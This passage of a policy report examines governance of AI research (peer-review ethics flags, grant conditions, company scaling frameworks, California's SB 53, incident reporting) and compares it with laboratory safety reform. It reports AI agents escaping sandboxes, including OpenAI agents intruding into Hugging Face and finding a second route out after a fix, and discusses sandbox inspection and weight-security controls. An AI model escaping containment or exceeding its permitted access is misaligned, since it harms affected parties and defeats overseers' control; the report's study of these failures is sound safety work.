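Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether ethics review changes the research itself. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. ICLR publishes rejected papers along with their reviews, so the team could look for later versions of flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 and compared each with the original:

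| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after ICLR rejected the paper. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

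The 17% may overstate or understate the flags' effect. Some of those authors may have changed their methods for other reasons, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. It also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may miss some of the strongest effects. Some concerns may have been mistaken, since usually only one of three to five reviewers raised them.

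The timing of the review is probably the bigger weakness. Authors have usually finished most of their experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper, so a flag comes too late for them to run those experiments in a sandbox. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review plans earlier, and to make authors disclose previous flags when they resubmit.

### Tying grant money to a review

Funders can act before the work starts, but many ask mainly about benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that criteria such as "societal needs" give applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

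Stanford University tried a stricter approach with its Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (2021). Researchers could not receive money from a major AI grant programme until they had discussed their project's risks with a panel drawn from across the university. The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year. In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

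This result is more encouraging than the one from ICLR, but the evidence is weaker, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, while Stanford asked people who had just received grants whether a condition of those grants had been useful. The panel also looked mostly at harms to society, such as unfair treatment of minority groups, rather than at containment. By 2021 its organisers were exploring whether to extend it to bioengineering, sustainability and other fields.

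### Company frameworks that grade safeguards

Companies have gone further than universities in writing rules for dangerous models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with "AI safety levels" modelled on biosafety levels. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must adopt the safeguards of the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

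Some of these safeguards are containment in the laboratory sense. Anthropic's non-binding plans for level 3, set out in October 2024, included giving employees only temporary access to a model's weights, requiring a colleague's approval for that access, and planting fake weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy lists four lapses. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also changed one set of tests without updating the policy, and did not design another set to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but the longer interval also made the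 rule easier to follow.

Anthropic loosened its precautions more clearly in May 2025, about a week before it released its first level 3 model. Its level 3 security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. It needed no outside permission to do this, whereas a university biosafety committee would have needed NIH's permission for a comparable step.

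Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version relies more on publishing goals and risk reports, and Anthropic says it will post the reports online with some redactions. In April, Anthropic updated the policy to clarify that it may pause development even where the policy does not require it.

The most important threshold for research inside the company concerns models that speed up AI research. In the 2026 version, a model crosses it by doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the 2018–2024 rate. Shortly before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of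 the model sabotaging work.

Anthropic still mostly oversees its own compliance. Staff can report violations internally. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has been able to request outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in these reports (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since given outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

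OpenAI's compliance with California's AI safety law is in dispute. In May 2026 the company published a framework in which it promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for the next three releases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

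Nobody seems to have compared companies' precautions before and after they adopted a framework. Amodei argues that frameworks spread good practice through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a precaution, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the precaution. The incentive is plausible, and resembles chemical companies telling students that employers care about safety, but he gives no figures.

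The incidents of 2026 suggest one limit of using a framework to grade a model. The failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic were in the set-up of particular tests, so a more accurate grade would not have revealed the unnoticed internet connection at Anthropic.

### A 14-day wait before research use

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", its staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, not a permanent commitment. It could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

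The 14-day wait gives Anthropic time to find problems before a new model starts working on its successors. Unlike prior approval in biology, it doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree before the research begins. It is too new to have produced results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that keeping to the wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. This estimate doesn't address whether the wait makes research safer. To learn that, Anthropic would have to record what its staff found during the 14 days and whether they ever postponed the research as a result.

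Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland, using a model, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Both may be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely slows the technology. Neither figure measures how much more secure the weights will be.

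### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. They must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

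The law's first big test showed how narrowly it defines a reportable incident. California concluded that the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A chemistry department with the same rule would not record a shattered flask unless it killed or injured someone. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

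Outsiders cannot easily tell how often companies have used the system, because *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The best evidence on under-reporting comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the two counts use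 the same definition, the public heard about no more than a third. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to tell.

The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The court could also count misleading statements to customers, which might raise the total a great deal.

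In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a death within ten days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company. The code covers more containment failures than California's definition does. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so companies could argue that it doesn't cover an accident with an experimental model.

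Whistleblower protection has similar gaps. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The act covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary researcher who notices an agent on the open internet may have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations. If the incident is not reportable, it may be hard to identify a law that was broken. The European code asks companies to tell staff every year how to raise concerns and not to retaliate against those who do.

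### Which laboratory reforms could carry over?

None of these measures closely resembles the laboratory reforms with the best evidence. The table shows what an AI version of each reform might look like.

| Laboratory reform | AI equivalent | What would have to be true for it to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | An outsider checks running experiments without notice and tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | The inspector knows which experiments exist and has access to the systems |
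| Prior approval | A reviewer approves the agent's network access, passwords and shutdown method before the run | Reviewers can pick out the few risky runs in advance, and someone checks that the real set-up matches the approved one |
| Funder conditions | Grants or computing time depend on a tested sandbox | Researchers cannot easily get the money or computers elsewhere, and the funder checks |
| Near-miss reporting | Researchers report failed barriers to a shared body, even if nothing bad happened | They notice the failures, and a report does not become evidence against them |
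| Free protective equipment | The university or company supplies ready-made sandboxes | The sandbox suits most experiments without extra work, and someone keeps testing it |
| Leader liability | The head of a group or company answers for known faults that nobody fixed | Victims can trace the harm to a group, and its leader knew of the fault and could have fixed it |

Inspection may work better in AI than in chemistry. A safety officer has to walk to a laboratory to see whether people are wearing goggles, but a short program could try to connect to the outside world from every sandbox on a campus each hour. Its first attempt could reveal a fault that allows intrusions, whereas a team that waited for an intrusion would need roughly 16,000 runs to have an even chance of seeing one, at the rate Anthropic found. The program would not find every weakness, because a capable agent might get out by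 a route the inspector had not thought of.

Universities would first need to know which research groups are running AI agents. UCLA had no complete list of its laboratories before the 2008 fire, and a group that rents computers online is even easier to overlook than a physical laboratory.

Ready-made sandboxes remove the excuse that isolation takes too long to set up. They may not be enough by themselves, since the University of California combined its free lab coats with inspections. Unlike a torn lab coat, which exposes one person, a flaw in a standard sandbox exposes every group that uses it.

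Conditions set by funders would affect professors who depend on grants or donated computing time. They would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research, and these companies have the most capable models. For companies, the conditions would have to come from a government licence or an important customer.

Liability can discourage companies from reporting near misses. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed dozens of incidents, and California is now suing it over many incidents of the same kind. Other companies may respond by disclosing less. A law could reduce this problem by protecting prompt reports and penalising companies that hide a failure or leave it uncorrected. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and no executive, so it doesn't test personal liability.

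### Is the comparison with laboratories sound?

One objection is that AI hazards are harder to grade than chemical ones. A chemist knows before opening the bottle that tert-butyllithium burns in air, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic's trouble with its research threshold shows that even extensive testing may not establish how hazardous a model is.

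Biologists graded recombinant DNA experiments by risk in the 1970s despite similar uncertainty, and relaxed some rules as they learned more. AI researchers could grade their experiments too, based on what the system can access, which they can list in advance. An agent with no network connection and no passwords needs less scrutiny than the same agent with both.

That reply only partly succeeds, because a model's abilities also affect how well the barrier holds. Unlike bacteria in a safety cabinet, AI agents can search for holes, and OpenAI's agents found a second way out after staff had repaired the first. A biosafety level can stay the same for decades, but a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. AI containment would therefore need regular testing against the newest models, as in computer security.

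A second objection is that researchers can move AI work elsewhere to avoid precautions. Biosafety level 3 work needs a special building, but a researcher who dislikes a university's sandbox can download a model and run it on a rented machine. Whole projects may also move, if strict rules at one company let a less careful competitor get ahead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement between countries.

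The laboratory evidence suggests that individual researchers are less determined to evade rules than this objection assumes. Most people who went without lab coats were mostly doing what was convenient. If the approved sandbox is quicker to start than a rented machine, most researchers will probably use it. Training the largest models also takes so much computing power that it is hard to hide. The objection is stronger for small groups using models that anyone can download, and for competition between companies or countries, which no campus safety office can influence.

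The third objection is that AI research has no agreed standard of safe practice. An inspector can record a missing lab coat because everyone knows the rule, but no such rule defines a violation in an AI experiment. A court would therefore find it hard to decide whether a leader had ignored one.

Laboratories also began without safety standards. The American Chemical Society's guide to evaluating research hazards, for example, came only after the Texas Tech explosion. AI researchers could start with a few rules that hardly anyone disputes, such as testing whether a supposedly isolated system is isolated.

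California instead lets each company write its own rules and then holds it to them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder told Fortune. OSHA's Laboratory Standard similarly lets universities write their own safety plans, and Texas Tech's plan left out explosives. It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague framework, so this approach gives careful companies a reason to promise less.
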